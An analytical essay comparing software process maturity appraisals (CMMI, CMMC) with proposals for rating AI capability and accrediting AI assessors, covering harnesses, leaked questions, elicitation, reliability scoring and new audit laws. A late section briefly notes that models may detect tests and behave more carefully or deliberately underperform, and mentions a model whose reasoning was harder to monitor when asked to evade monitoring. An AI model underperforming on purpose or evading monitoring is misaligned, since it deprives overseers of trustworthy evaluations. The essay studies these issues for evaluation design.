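How closely ratings track performance may depend a great deal on organization size. In *Validating the ISO/IEC 15504 Measures of Software Development Process Capability*, El Emam and Birk (1999) used SPICE data from projects around the world to compare the ratings of three processes (design, coding, and integration and testing) with six measures of performance, such as keeping to budget and satisfying customers. A link counted if the correlation was at least 0.3 and statistically significant. Seven of the 18 possible links met that standard in organizations with more than 50 IT staff, five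 of them involving design, but only one did in smaller organizations.

A correlation of 0.3 is modest, since it accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in performance. The result for small organizations is more worrying for CMMI, because most of its appraised units are about that small. Some of those units belong to larger companies, though, and CMMI has changed since 1999. These data can't show whether it now suits small firms better or worse. To explain the result, El Emam and Birk suggest that the ratings may not measure the right things in small organizations, or that formal processes may matter less there. When six people share a room, for example, a developer can find out what changed by asking. Either way, a buyer learns less from a small firm's level.

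### Self-reports and missing failures

El Emam and Birk collected their performance data by questionnaire, which is a common weakness in the field. In an earlier survey they review, people from organizations with higher CMM levels more often described their quality, productivity and morale as good or excellent. But they knew their organization's level when they answered, and someone who has spent two years getting a firm to level 3 has good reason to believe that it helped. CMMI's performance reports have part of the same problem, because organizations set their own targets.

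El Emam and Birk explain a different problem with case studies. A company that spent heavily on process improvement and gained nothing is unlikely to publish the story. It may not even know that it gained nothing, because immature organizations rarely keep good records of defects and effort. The published cases therefore come mostly from companies that improved and could prove it. Motorola's figures may be accurate and still give a buyer little basis for predicting what the next company will achieve.

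Defense contracts are a partial exception, since the government can require suppliers to report cost and schedule whether the results are good or bad. In a study of US Air Force contract records, projects at higher CMM levels generally came closer to their planned cost and schedule. The study predates CMMI; otherwise I would give its result more weight than most of the success stories.

El Emam and Birk also review a study of 15 projects within a single organization. It found no strong evidence that higher-rated projects performed better, although every relationship was in the expected direction.

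PARS also omits failed appraisals, because it shows only current ratings that suppliers agreed to publish. Appraisals also often reach their target level. *Lessons Learned Conducting a Level 5 SCAMPI* (Byrnes, 2004) described four appraisals at levels 4 and 5 within 12 months, in which all four clients reached their target and one exceeded it. Byrnes was a lead appraiser at Integrated System Diagnostics, the firm that later found Deloitte's California project short of level 3.

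His clients rehearsed thoroughly. The ideal schedule had a light appraisal a year before the real one, a fuller one six months before, and a readiness review two months before. In his example, findings about missing documents fell from 188 at the first rehearsal to 44 at the readiness review. A unit that still looked weak could postpone the real appraisal.

A perfect pass rate is therefore equally compatible with strict and lenient appraisals. A better test would compare units that barely reached level 3 with units that barely missed it, tracking their defects and deadlines for a few years. If reaching the level reflects more than a unit's wish to have it, the two groups should differ at least slightly. The CMMI Institute holds the grades needed for such a study, but it would have to include those of the units that failed.

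### When buyers demand a level

The Defense Department had no policy requiring suppliers to have a maturity level, but many of its program offices asked for one in their calls for bids. The department regarded CMMI mainly as a tool for internal improvement, and according to the 2007 article, buyers expected too much from a level.

*A critical look at software capability evaluations* (Bollinger and McGowan, 1991) argued that the SEI's grading system was unfair and too narrow a basis for judging a software organization. *Maintain control*, a 2002 editorial in Route Fifty, noted that claiming a level was much easier than verifying one, since the SEI itself didn't confer levels. An article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's accused the industry of misusing models like the CMM to claim that its products were better.

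A firm that needs level 3 for a contract has a reason to coach its staff and look for a lenient appraiser, which may inflate ratings. A firm's level would then partly reflect how well it prepares for appraisals.

Humphrey and Curtis (1991), in *Comments on 'a critical look'*, defended the SEI's program, saying that Bollinger and McGowan's article had a serious flaw because the SEI's instructions to evaluators limited the grade's role in awarding contracts. On this view, buyers are at fault if they treat a level as a pass mark. That is a fair defense of the method, but it doesn't help much if buyers ignore the instructions, as the department's own program offices apparently did 15 years later.

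Customer demand for ratings can also improve how firms work. Byrnes's schedule leaves months between rehearsals for firms to fix their processes and use the new ones. A firm that starts reviewing its code because a customer insists on level 3 may still find more defects. But whether the improvement is real depends on what happens after the appraisal, and the department complained that suppliers didn't always use their processes on new projects.

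The department's findings fit the critics' account but don't prove it. Poor appraiser training or the model's vagueness about levels 4 and 5 could have inflated ratings even with no contract at stake. Separating these causes would require comparing appraisals that firms ordered for bids with those they ordered for their own use.

The department preferred a profile of capability levels to a single maturity level. A buyer of safety-critical software could then look at a supplier's level for testing and ignore areas that mattered less to the contract. Suppliers would still have a reason to inflate their ratings in the areas that buyers cared about, but one borderline grade would no longer decide the whole result.

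## What an assessor of AI capability would have to measure

Several AI developers sort AI systems into levels, and the people who wrote the scale or built the system usually assign the level. An independent assessor would need rules of evidence, as a lead appraiser does. Some of the CMMI rules would work well for AI, but others would be hard to apply because AI systems change much faster than firms and give different results in different setups.

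### Who assigns the levels today

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) presents the best-known scale for ranking progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI roughly means AI at least as capable as a person at most tasks. An "Emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "Competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, an "Expert" one the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Each level has a narrow version, for one clearly defined kind of task, and a general version.

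Morris and colleagues placed some well-known systems on the scale but called the placements approximate. They put the ChatGPT of 2023 at Emerging because it was competent only at some tasks, such as short essays. They did not propose a test and hesitated to set the share of tasks a system must pass, though they expected it to be very high and probably below 100 percent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel later objected to the split between narrow and general systems and proposed five degrees of generality.

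Google DeepMind's successor to the scale gives each system a profile instead of a single level. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, and compares the system with a sample of adults in each. The sample includes adults with at least an upper secondary education, whether or not they have the skill in question, so a system that writes code better than half of them has mostly beaten people who can't program.

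Burnell and colleagues want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results, which is close to what a lead appraiser would do. But several faculties didn't yet have good tests, so *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest to build them.

OpenAI's scale has five stages, according to Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024): chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations, the last being AI that can do the work of a whole organization. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward 'human-level' problem solving* reported that OpenAI's senior leaders drew up the stages and told employees at a July 2024 meeting that the company was at the first but close to the second. The article mentions a demonstration at that meeting, but no test that a system must pass to move up.

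The thresholds in developers' safety frameworks matter more in practice because crossing one obliges the developer to add protections. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy treats the ability to do AI research autonomously as one such threshold, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that the model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's own framework. OpenAI made that decision itself, using evidence from its own tests and from outside experts.

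A supplier always wants a higher CMMI level, but whether an AI developer wants a higher score depends on what is being measured. A high score for general ability attracts customers, while crossing a safety threshold brings costs and delays. OpenAI's announcement shows that a developer will sometimes declare that its model has crossed such a threshold, although this also advertises the model as powerful. An assessor would have to watch for inflated scores on general ability and half-hearted testing for safety thresholds.

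### The unit: a model and everything around it

A CMMI level applies to one organizational unit, which the disclosure statement describes. The corresponding unit in AI is harder to define because a model does little by itself. Software around the model, called a harness, passes it the task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. Whoever runs the model also chooses its tools and how much computing power it can use.

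ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of simple video games whose rules the player has to work out without instructions, shows how much this matters. ARC Prize, the organization behind the test, ran GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and published the scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its standard harness works the same way for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes that a model writes. The other harness uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's private reasoning between moves and condensing long histories.

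Astra's best score was 62.7 percent in the standard harness and 99.9 percent in the harness with OpenAI's features. The higher score cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Even with reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 96.7 percent in the harness with OpenAI's features.

Both scores are legitimate. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between developers, while the other is closer to what OpenAI's customers use. ARC Prize now reports both, with labels. Scores quoted without the labels can mislead. One widely quoted comparison gave Astra 99.9 percent and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8 percent. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the scores came from different harnesses, and admitted that TNW had printed the comparison too. A buyer makes a similar mistake by treating one division's CMMI maturity level as evidence about another division.

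Burnell and colleagues recommend rating the whole system, including its tools, because developers often don't disclose how the parts work and customers never use the model alone. But tools can change what a test measures. If a model looks up the answers to a history quiz, for example, the quiz tests its ability to search rather than its memory of history. If the level depends on a comparison with people, those people should have the same tools.

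Safeguards raise a similar problem. OpenAI ran its main cybersecurity tests on Astra without the safeguards in the launched version, which refuses to write proof-of-concept attacks. A company choosing a security tool needs a rating of the product on sale, but a regulator worried about theft of the model, or about users bypassing the safeguards, needs one of the model without them.

An AI rating should therefore name the model version, harness, tools, reasoning setting, safeguards and budget. This description is longer than most maturity levels need, but the developer can copy nearly all of it from the test's configuration file.

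### The sample of tasks

In a CMMI appraisal, software samples projects from a finite list. Nobody can list every task that people might give an AI system, so the assessor first has to decide which tasks the rating covers.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wanted the tasks in *Humanity's First Exam* to be easy for people. They collected elementary AI mistakes that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one model on a panel of five got it wrong in four tries. They later dropped ambiguous questions and those that fewer than three out of four people solved. Of 321 questions, 136 remained, each with three variants that changed names, order or layout but not the task.

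The researchers deliberately chose questions that models get wrong, which is a good way to find weaknesses but doesn't show how often models fail in ordinary use. A CMMI team would get a similarly skewed picture if it sampled only projects with unhappy customers.

Mathematics is an even clearer example. Depending on the problems used, an assessor could give GPT-6 Astra nearly full marks for research mathematics or almost none. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Astra scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4, its top section of 43 research-level problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra 68 problems that no mathematician had solved by August 2026, and it scored 3 percent. Bloom picked them from 652 open problems for their importance and difficulty, a method that Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* calls highly subjective.

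An assessor could borrow the idea of sampling factors, which divide a CMMI unit's projects into subgroups that work differently. One obvious factor for AI is whether a task includes images. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, the top nine models answered consistently on 83 to 97 percent of text-only question groups, but only 64 to 89 percent of those with images. An assessor who sampled mostly text tasks would miss much of that weakness.

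The tasks can also contain errors. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the FrontierMath problems, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42 percent of them. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. If right answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a system that solved every Tier 4 problem would have scored only 62 percent.

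Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the corrections raised scores across the board but barely changed the models' ranking. Errors of this kind do little harm to a ranking, but they could put a model at the wrong level if levels have fixed pass marks.

### Two kinds of evidence

CMMI requires both documents and statements from staff, since each can expose a weakness in the other. Asking a model whether it can do a task is a poor substitute for an interview, because a model's description of its own abilities is sometimes wrong. An assessor would do better to combine test scores with evidence that could be wrong for different reasons.

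To assess Astra's cybersecurity capability, OpenAI measured how often it could turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also used expert-led assessments, which found that Astra could break into well-protected web browsers through previously unknown flaws. Astra might have done well on the known flaws partly by remembering published solutions, but that can't explain its success with unknown ones. Burnell and colleagues likewise want developers to test a system on the real work it will do, whatever its scores on general tests.

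Records of how a system reached its answer are also useful. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which models, mostly small ones, made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of them, the model had worked out the correct result step by step and then written down a different one. In those cases, an assessor who saw only the score would conclude that the model couldn't do the task, when its only error was in writing down the final answer.

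Grading is less of a problem than in CMMI, at least for questions with a definite answer. Kelly and colleagues used one AI model to grade all the answers, and a check by a second model cast doubt on only 3 percent of the answers marked wrong. They also had two models independently classify the causes of failures. The models agreed in 84 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.81. The median kappa for software assessors in the SPICE trials was 0.62, but the tasks were different, and two language models may make the same mistakes, which high agreement would conceal.

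### Combining the results

In CMMI, one weak practice can block a level. The rule for combining individual results matters at least as much for AI, because a system may repeat a task thousands of times a day. If a system gets a task right 95 percent of the time and each try is independent, a user who needs ten correct results in a row will get them only about 60 percent of the time (0.95^10).

Kelly and colleagues measured this effect. Each question and its three variants formed a group, and under their strictest rule a model had to answer all four versions correctly four times each, making 16 correct answers. These are the results for four of their 18 models:

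| Model | One try | Same question right four times | All 16 right | At least one of 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% | 99.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% | 98.8% |

The five best models scored 96 to 98 percent on single tries but averaged 86 percent under the strictest rule, which requires every answer to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 is less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29 points behind under the strictest rule. With a pass mark of 90 percent, three of these four models would pass on single tries, one would pass under the strictest rule, and all four would pass if one correct answer out of 16 were enough.

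An assessor has to measure the strict result directly, because it can't be calculated from the single-try score. Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 tries right 80.5 percent of the time. If its errors had been independent, it would have done so only 49 percent of the time (0.956 to the power of 16). It did better because a model that answers a question correctly once will usually do so again. But its errors on different versions of a question were almost independent. Four versions at 93.8 percent each would give 77 percent, close to the measured figure. Repeating one question many times would therefore make a model look more dependable than it is, so the assessor also has to vary the question.

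On the final set of questions, 90.8 percent of individual human answers were correct. But each person saw only one version of a question, so nobody knows how people would do under the strictest rule. A level defined as "human reliability" would first require that comparison.

The right rule for scoring repeated tries depends on the purpose. For bookkeeping, every entry has to be correct. For a dangerous ability such as breaking into computers, one success in many tries may be enough, because an attacker can discard the failures. The choice of rule can change the score considerably. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that the older model GPT-5 solved 29 percent of the problems in the easier tiers in one try, but 46 percent if any of 32 tries counted.

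The assessor also has to combine results from different skills. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a rule much like CMMI's, in which a system must pass a threshold in every family of abilities, judged by its worst result in each. Current models would often do badly under this rule. Gemini 4 Hydrogen, for example, answered consistently on 93 percent of the question groups in mathematics and symbol handling but on only 48 percent of those about images. A company that wants help with spreadsheets has no reason to reject the model for its weakness with images. A profile with one result per skill, like the one from Burnell and colleagues, serves such a buyer better than one overall level. The Defense Department similarly preferred capability profiles to maturity levels.

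Whatever the rule, the assessor should set the pass marks before seeing any scores. Otherwise a developer could argue for a lower pass mark after learning how its model did. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), another proposal for AI levels, requires one of its main thresholds to be published before the audit period begins.

### When a rating should expire

A benchmark appraisal's rating lasts three years. Scores on FrontierMath's Tier 4 show why that would be too long for AI. The best score was about 5 percent when the test came out in July 2025 (QbitAI, 2026, *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*). GPT-5 Pro then reached 13 percent and GPT-5.4 Pro 38 percent (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*). After the test was corrected in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had 88 percent, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. The corrections account for some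 of the rise, but not most of it. A rating that meant "best in the world at mathematics" in July 2025 would have meant very little 14 months later, with almost two years left before it expired.

In one respect an AI rating should last longer than a maturity level. A firm's best people leave and its habits slip, but a fixed version of a model stays the same. What changes is everything around it:

- Developers replace versions quickly. Google withdrew Gemini 3.5 Flash and sent its users to a newer model before Kelly and colleagues could run their final tests, and 16 of the 18 models they did test came out after they had finished collecting questions in July 2026.
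- People find better ways to use the same model, so its measured ability can rise without any change to the model.
- Computing gets cheaper. The price of reaching a given test score has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, according to one estimate that Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, cite. At that rate, a result that costs $300 today would cost between 30 cents and $2.40 in three years.

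The falling price matters most for safety thresholds. If a model can't carry out an attack on a $300 budget, that result is reassuring only until $300 buys many times as much.

It would make more sense to tie a rating's expiry to events. A rating could expire when the developer changes the model, tools or safeguards, or when someone finds serious errors in the test, and after about six months even if neither happens. Buyers might find this inconvenient, but rerunning a set of tests is much easier than repeating an appraisal.

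### Leaked questions, effort and test awareness

Firms are meant to study the published CMMI model, and a firm that learns from it what good planning looks like and then plans that way has earned its level. But a test of AI capability can become invalid if its questions and answers end up in an AI model's training data, because the model may then repeat an answer it couldn't have worked out.

GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test that uses known software flaws. Because answers to those flaws could have leaked, OpenAI built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39 percent on that version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell from 78.5 to 5.5 percent. Leaked answers could explain part of these drops, but the newer flaws may simply have been harder to exploit.

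A better check compares a model's scores on questions its developer has seen with its scores on similar questions the developer hasn't. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems, while Epoch AI withholds the rest. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that in the easier tiers, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 52 percent on the problems OpenAI could see and 42 percent on the others. In Tier 4 it scored 25 percent on the problems OpenAI could see and 55 percent on the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is mildly reassuring, but Tier 4 had only 48 problems at the time, so the comparison could have missed a moderate advantage from OpenAI's access.

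Assessors would therefore need a private supply of questions that they keep replacing. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions. Answers to unsolved mathematical problems can't leak until someone solves them, but these problems can test only the most advanced abilities.

A second difficulty is that the result depends on how hard the tester tries to bring out the model's ability, a process researchers call elicitation. Puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI staff read through some of the attempts and found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest part of long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing two settings raised the same model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

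Deloitte lost some credit in California because it handed over evidence late, which is a little like poor elicitation. But Deloitte knew what documents it had, while OpenAI had to investigate before it understood what its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could do on this test.

A high score on fresh questions shows that a system has an ability, but a low score may only mean that the tester used the wrong settings. It is therefore much harder to show that a model is below a safety threshold than to show that it is above one, and the developer has a commercial reason to stop testing early. An assessor should ask for results at several effort settings. Claude Sonnet 5.5, for instance, got every answer right on 35 percent of the question groups in *Humanity's First Exam* at low effort and on 68 percent at maximum effort.

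Finally, a model may notice signs that it is being tested and behave differently than it would at work, either by being more careful than usual or by doing worse than it could. Employees also behave well when appraisers visit, but a CMMI team can look at minutes and test results from months before. The nearest equivalent for AI is to compare test results with records of ordinary use. Reading a model's written reasoning can also help, though perhaps less as models improve. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring.

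### Repeating the test

Unlike CMMI appraisers, AI testers routinely repeat their tests. Kelly and colleagues collected six answers from each of 18 models to each of 544 questions, 58,752 in all, so they could give every score a margin of error. A model also can't learn from the first round, as an interviewee might, unless testers let it keep notes from that round.

The cost is also manageable. The ARC-AGI-3 runs with GPT-6 Astra cost between about $17,000 and $50,000 each, and the 68 open problems cost at most $300 each, or $20,400 per model. The cheapest of these cost less than observing one new lead appraiser at work, and many tests with short questions cost even less.

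Rerunning a test can reveal instability that the total score doesn't show. GPT-5 Pro scored 13 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4 in each of two runs, but it solved 17 percent of the problems across both runs because it didn't solve all the same ones each time. Two assessors with one run each would therefore have reported the same score but disagreed about which problems the model could solve. Reruns can't reveal faulty questions, though, and those in FrontierMath would have produced the same wrong scores however often anyone ran them.

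### Rating the testing instead of the system

An assessor could avoid many of these difficulties by rating how well a developer tests its systems, which would be much closer to an ordinary CMMI appraisal. The team would use test logs and staff interviews to check whether the developer records the version, harness and budget behind every score, keeps test questions away from the people who train the models, and tries several setups before concluding that a model lacks an ability.

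OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra shows what such a team might find. To its credit, OpenAI looked for leaked answers and disclosed in a footnote that it had changed two settings for ARC-AGI-3. But its tables give each model's best score at any effort level, so a customer who uses a lower one may get worse results than the tables suggest.

A rating of this kind could outlast several model versions, so a yearly renewal might be enough. Assessors also wouldn't need to get more out of a developer's models than the developer can, which few outsiders could do.

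But good procedures don't guarantee correct results. The Defense Department found suppliers performing below their appraised levels, and many of the hundreds of expert-vetted problems in FrontierMath were wrong. Most buyers and regulators also want to know what a particular system can do, which a rating of the testing process doesn't measure.

Rating a developer's process is more feasible today than assigning AI systems a general level, because nobody has settled which tasks, pass mark or comparison group to use for such a level. Rating a system on one kind of task in one stated setup is already practical. The process rating and this narrower system rating would work best together. The assessor could appraise the developer's testing once a year and, at each major release, rerun a random selection of the developer's tests and add some private questions. If the assessor's scores differed from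 the developer's by more than chance would explain, the developer would have to account for the difference before either rating was considered valid.

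## How a profession of AI capability assessors could be accredited

Several organizations already test what AI systems can do, but apparently nobody certifies their testers. The AI credentials available in late 2026 qualify people to judge how an organization manages AI, and new audit laws mostly call for the same skill. A profession that rated AI systems would have to build most of its institutions from scratch. The closest precedent is a US cybersecurity scheme for defense contractors, which divides the work among more organizations than CMMI does. The Defense Department suspended the scheme's outside assessments in July 2026.

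### Who tests AI systems today

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests leading models, often before release, under voluntary agreements with developers. METR, a nonprofit in California, is best known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can finish on their own. Both examine the systems themselves, so their work comes closest to rating capability. But neither licenses testers, so a new testing firm couldn't send its staff to either for a recognized certificate.

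The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) wants to turn such work into a regular audit. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, launched it in January 2026. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he describes it as a think tank that is working out how to make outside audits of frontier AI effective and universal. He envisions audits that would verify developers' claims about safety and security and evaluate their systems and practices. Auditors would need secure access to information that developers don't publish.

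*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how far outsiders can rely on an audit, not how capable the AI is. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*, level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models. Level 4 would be "treaty-grade", presumably strong enough for rival governments to trust. A capability rating could include an assurance level, since a finding that a model can't carry out some attack would be weak evidence at level 1 but much stronger at level 4.

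### Credentials for judging organizations

The international standard ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, which are organizations' policies, responsibilities and procedures for handling AI (ISO, 2025). These bodies may certify organizations that provide, develop or use AI (IEC, 2025). A certifier that meets the standard can confirm that a bank has a sound procedure for testing its chatbot, but this doesn't qualify it to rate the chatbot.

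ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit credential, introduced in 2025, is for people who already hold an audit qualification. It covers AI governance, AI operations and audit techniques, so it too is mainly about an organization's controls.

The CMMI Institute now trains lead appraisers to use its AI Maturity model (AIM). Its *CMMI AIM Lead Appraiser Training* describes a one-day online course that costs $1,750 and includes an exam. Applicants must be certified lead appraisers with six months' experience of AI adoption. They should, for example, know the difference between supervised and unsupervised learning and be able to explain AI results to people without a technical background. The certificate lasts three years and allows holders to lead AIM appraisals up to level 3, or up to level 5 if they also hold the high-maturity certificate.

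That may be enough to appraise how a company uses AI, since the appraiser already knows the method. But none of the three credentials qualifies anyone to test a frontier model, which takes different skills, such as building a test harness, writing questions the model hasn't seen and noticing when a low score comes from a bad setup.

### What the law asks for

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) is the first American law to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), large developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations under the law and assesses its internal controls.

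Suppose a developer's published safety framework promises to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons. The auditor would check whether the developer ran the tests and whether its controls would catch a skipped test, and could do both without measuring what the model can do. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the audits more broadly, as examining the risks of models and the steps taken against them, so some auditors may repeat a few tests.

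Illinois's frontier AI safety law requires auditors to have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier AI safety. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law has detailed rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing the audit report, and that neither California nor New York requires independent audits. Cooley (2026), another law firm, says developers will have to demonstrate that their safety processes work as intended, whereas earlier laws only required them to document those processes. Developers will want to show that their auditors are competent, and a recognized certificate would be the obvious way to do so. The law may therefore create demand for professional assessors before such a profession exists.

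The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to capability rating. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), developers whose models could pose "systemic risks" are to give external evaluators free access to test them. Some readers take the code and the EU's AI Act to imply a need for independent auditors. Even with free access, somebody still has to pay for the evaluators' time and decide who is qualified.

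The UK government's 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance proposed developing a profession, starting with a code of ethics and a skills framework and working toward professional certification. Capability testing is only one part of the AI assurance that the roadmap covers.

### A cybersecurity scheme with separate roles

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which is distinct from CMMI despite the similar name, checks whether defense contractors protect sensitive government information. The Defense Department has required this protection since 2016 and at first accepted contractors' own assurances that they complied. In 2019, its inspector general found that contractors didn't consistently comply. Congress then told the department to build a consistent system, according to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

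A contractor's CMMC level depends on how sensitive its information is:

- Level 1 has 15 security requirements, and contractors assess themselves every year.
- Level 2 has 110 requirements and an assessment every three years. For defense-related information, an outside assessment firm has to do it.
- Level 3 adds another 24 requirements, and the government's own assessors check them.

The main difference from CMMI is in who does which job:

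| Job | CMMC | CMMI |
|---|---|---|
| Write the requirements | The government | CMMI Institute |
| Approve the firms that do the work | The Cyber AB, a nonprofit under a government contract | CMMI Institute |
| Certify individual assessors | ISACA | CMMI Institute, which ISACA owns |
| Assess the client | Assessment firms, or the government at level 3 | Partner firms and their lead appraisers |
| Overrule a result | The government | CMMI Institute |

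ISACA took over the certification of individuals for CMMC from a subsidiary of the Cyber AB, with the handover planned to finish by April 2026. It therefore has a role in both CMMI and CMMC, but in CMMC it doesn't own the requirements, approve the firms or decide whether a result stands.

### How CMMC has worked so far

The separation of roles didn't prevent conflicts of interest among the accreditation body's directors. In 2021 several of them also worked as cybersecurity consultants, which critics said gave them an unfair advantage in profiting from the program, according to Nextgov's *DOD's Cybersecurity Accreditation Partner Working to Address Conflict of Interest Issues* (2021).

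Oversight had gaps as well. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) examined how 11 assessment firms had received their authorization. The Cyber AB had not adequately verified that any of the 11 had both a certified assessor and a certified quality control lead. For four firms it hadn't checked whether the quality control lead was certified, and for two it had no signed agreement and code of conduct on file. These paperwork failures don't show that any assessor was incompetent. But the Defense Department had no process of its own for checking the Cyber AB's work, so the failures were found only by an outside audit. When the report came out, officials had not agreed to adequate action on five of its ten recommendations.

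The next problem was assessor capacity. In December 2025 the scheme had 92 authorized firms and 633 certified assessors, while the department buys from about 200,000 companies. GAO found that officials had not documented what they would do if there were too few assessors. They could grant waivers, but frequent waivers would defeat the purpose of the scheme. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) cites experts who said the department needed thousands of third-party assessors instead of about a hundred.

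The supply of assessors did grow. By August 2026 there were more than 110 firms and 1,100 certified assessors, according to The Cyber AB (2026), and about 2,000 contractors had earned level 2 certificates since early 2025. That is roughly 1,300 a year. If only one in ten of the 200,000 companies needed an outside assessment every three years, the firms would have to do about 6,700 a year, about five times the current rate.

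On 13 July 2026, the Defense Department suspended the phase of CMMC that would have made outside assessments a general requirement four months later. *About CMMC* (Department of War, the department's new name) gives the reasons as speed and lower barriers for small and unconventional suppliers. The Small Business Administration welcomed the decision because of the costs to small contractors (SBA, 2026). In 2021, the department had estimated that an assessment would cost $4,042 to $117,768, depending on the type. For now, contractors assess themselves and the government checks a few. *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day 'reform' review* (Wakeman, 2026) reported the start of a review, which drew more than 1,100 responses.

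SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reported that more than half of respondents supported the pause. Many of them would have had to pay for an assessment, so this is good evidence that contractors disliked the scheme but doesn't reliably show whether it worked. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the department's task force outlined several short- and medium-term steps in late October.

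Self-assessment, the alternative to outside assessment, doesn't look good either. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported that contractors doubted their own self-assessed scores even as those scores reached a record high. The Cyber AB has an interest in outside assessment, but it also had to meet the same 110 requirements, and it admitted that its self-assessments were less rigorous than the practice assessment it paid for and the government assessment that followed. It blames a conflict of interest, since technical staff who report a weakness to their bosses may seem to be reporting their own poor work. AI developers have the same conflict.

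CMMC's troubles are therefore better evidence of problems with cost and scale than of a flaw in dividing the roles. They don't show whether the 2,000 certificates are accurate, which the department could check by having its own assessors repeat the assessments behind a random sample.

### Who should own the scale

The CMMI Institute owns the CMMI model and earns more when more firms seek a rating. The CMMC level 2 requirements come from a free publication by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency. Neither the Cyber AB nor an assessment firm can relax them to attract clients.

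Public ownership is slow, however. The edition that CMMC uses dates from February 2020, and the department took almost three years to turn the simplified plan it announced in November 2021 into a final rule. An AI test that old would be useless, so a public body could own only the parts that change slowly: what each AI capability level means, which details a rating must include, and how to score repeated attempts. A technical group could then replace the test tasks every few months without a new regulation.

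Developers would have to advise both groups, because they know best how to run their models, but they shouldn't set the pass marks. The CMMI Institute's AI model shows how easily these roles mix. IBM Consulting sponsored the working group that wrote its AI content, and was then one of three organizations evaluated in the pilot, according to ISACA. More than 25 experts took part and 100 companies commented, so IBM did not write the model alone, and a pilot partly tests the method. But buyers would have good reason to distrust an AI capability level if the company that received it had paid to develop the scale.

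### Who should certify assessors, and who should check the certifier

The CMMI Institute trains lead appraiser candidates in its own course and then certifies them. It is unclear whether anyone accredits it to do so. In CMMC, approved publishers write the courses, approved companies teach them, and ISACA sets the exam requirements and certifies the people who pass. A CMMC lead assessor also needs five years' experience in cybersecurity, five in management and three in assessment or auditing.

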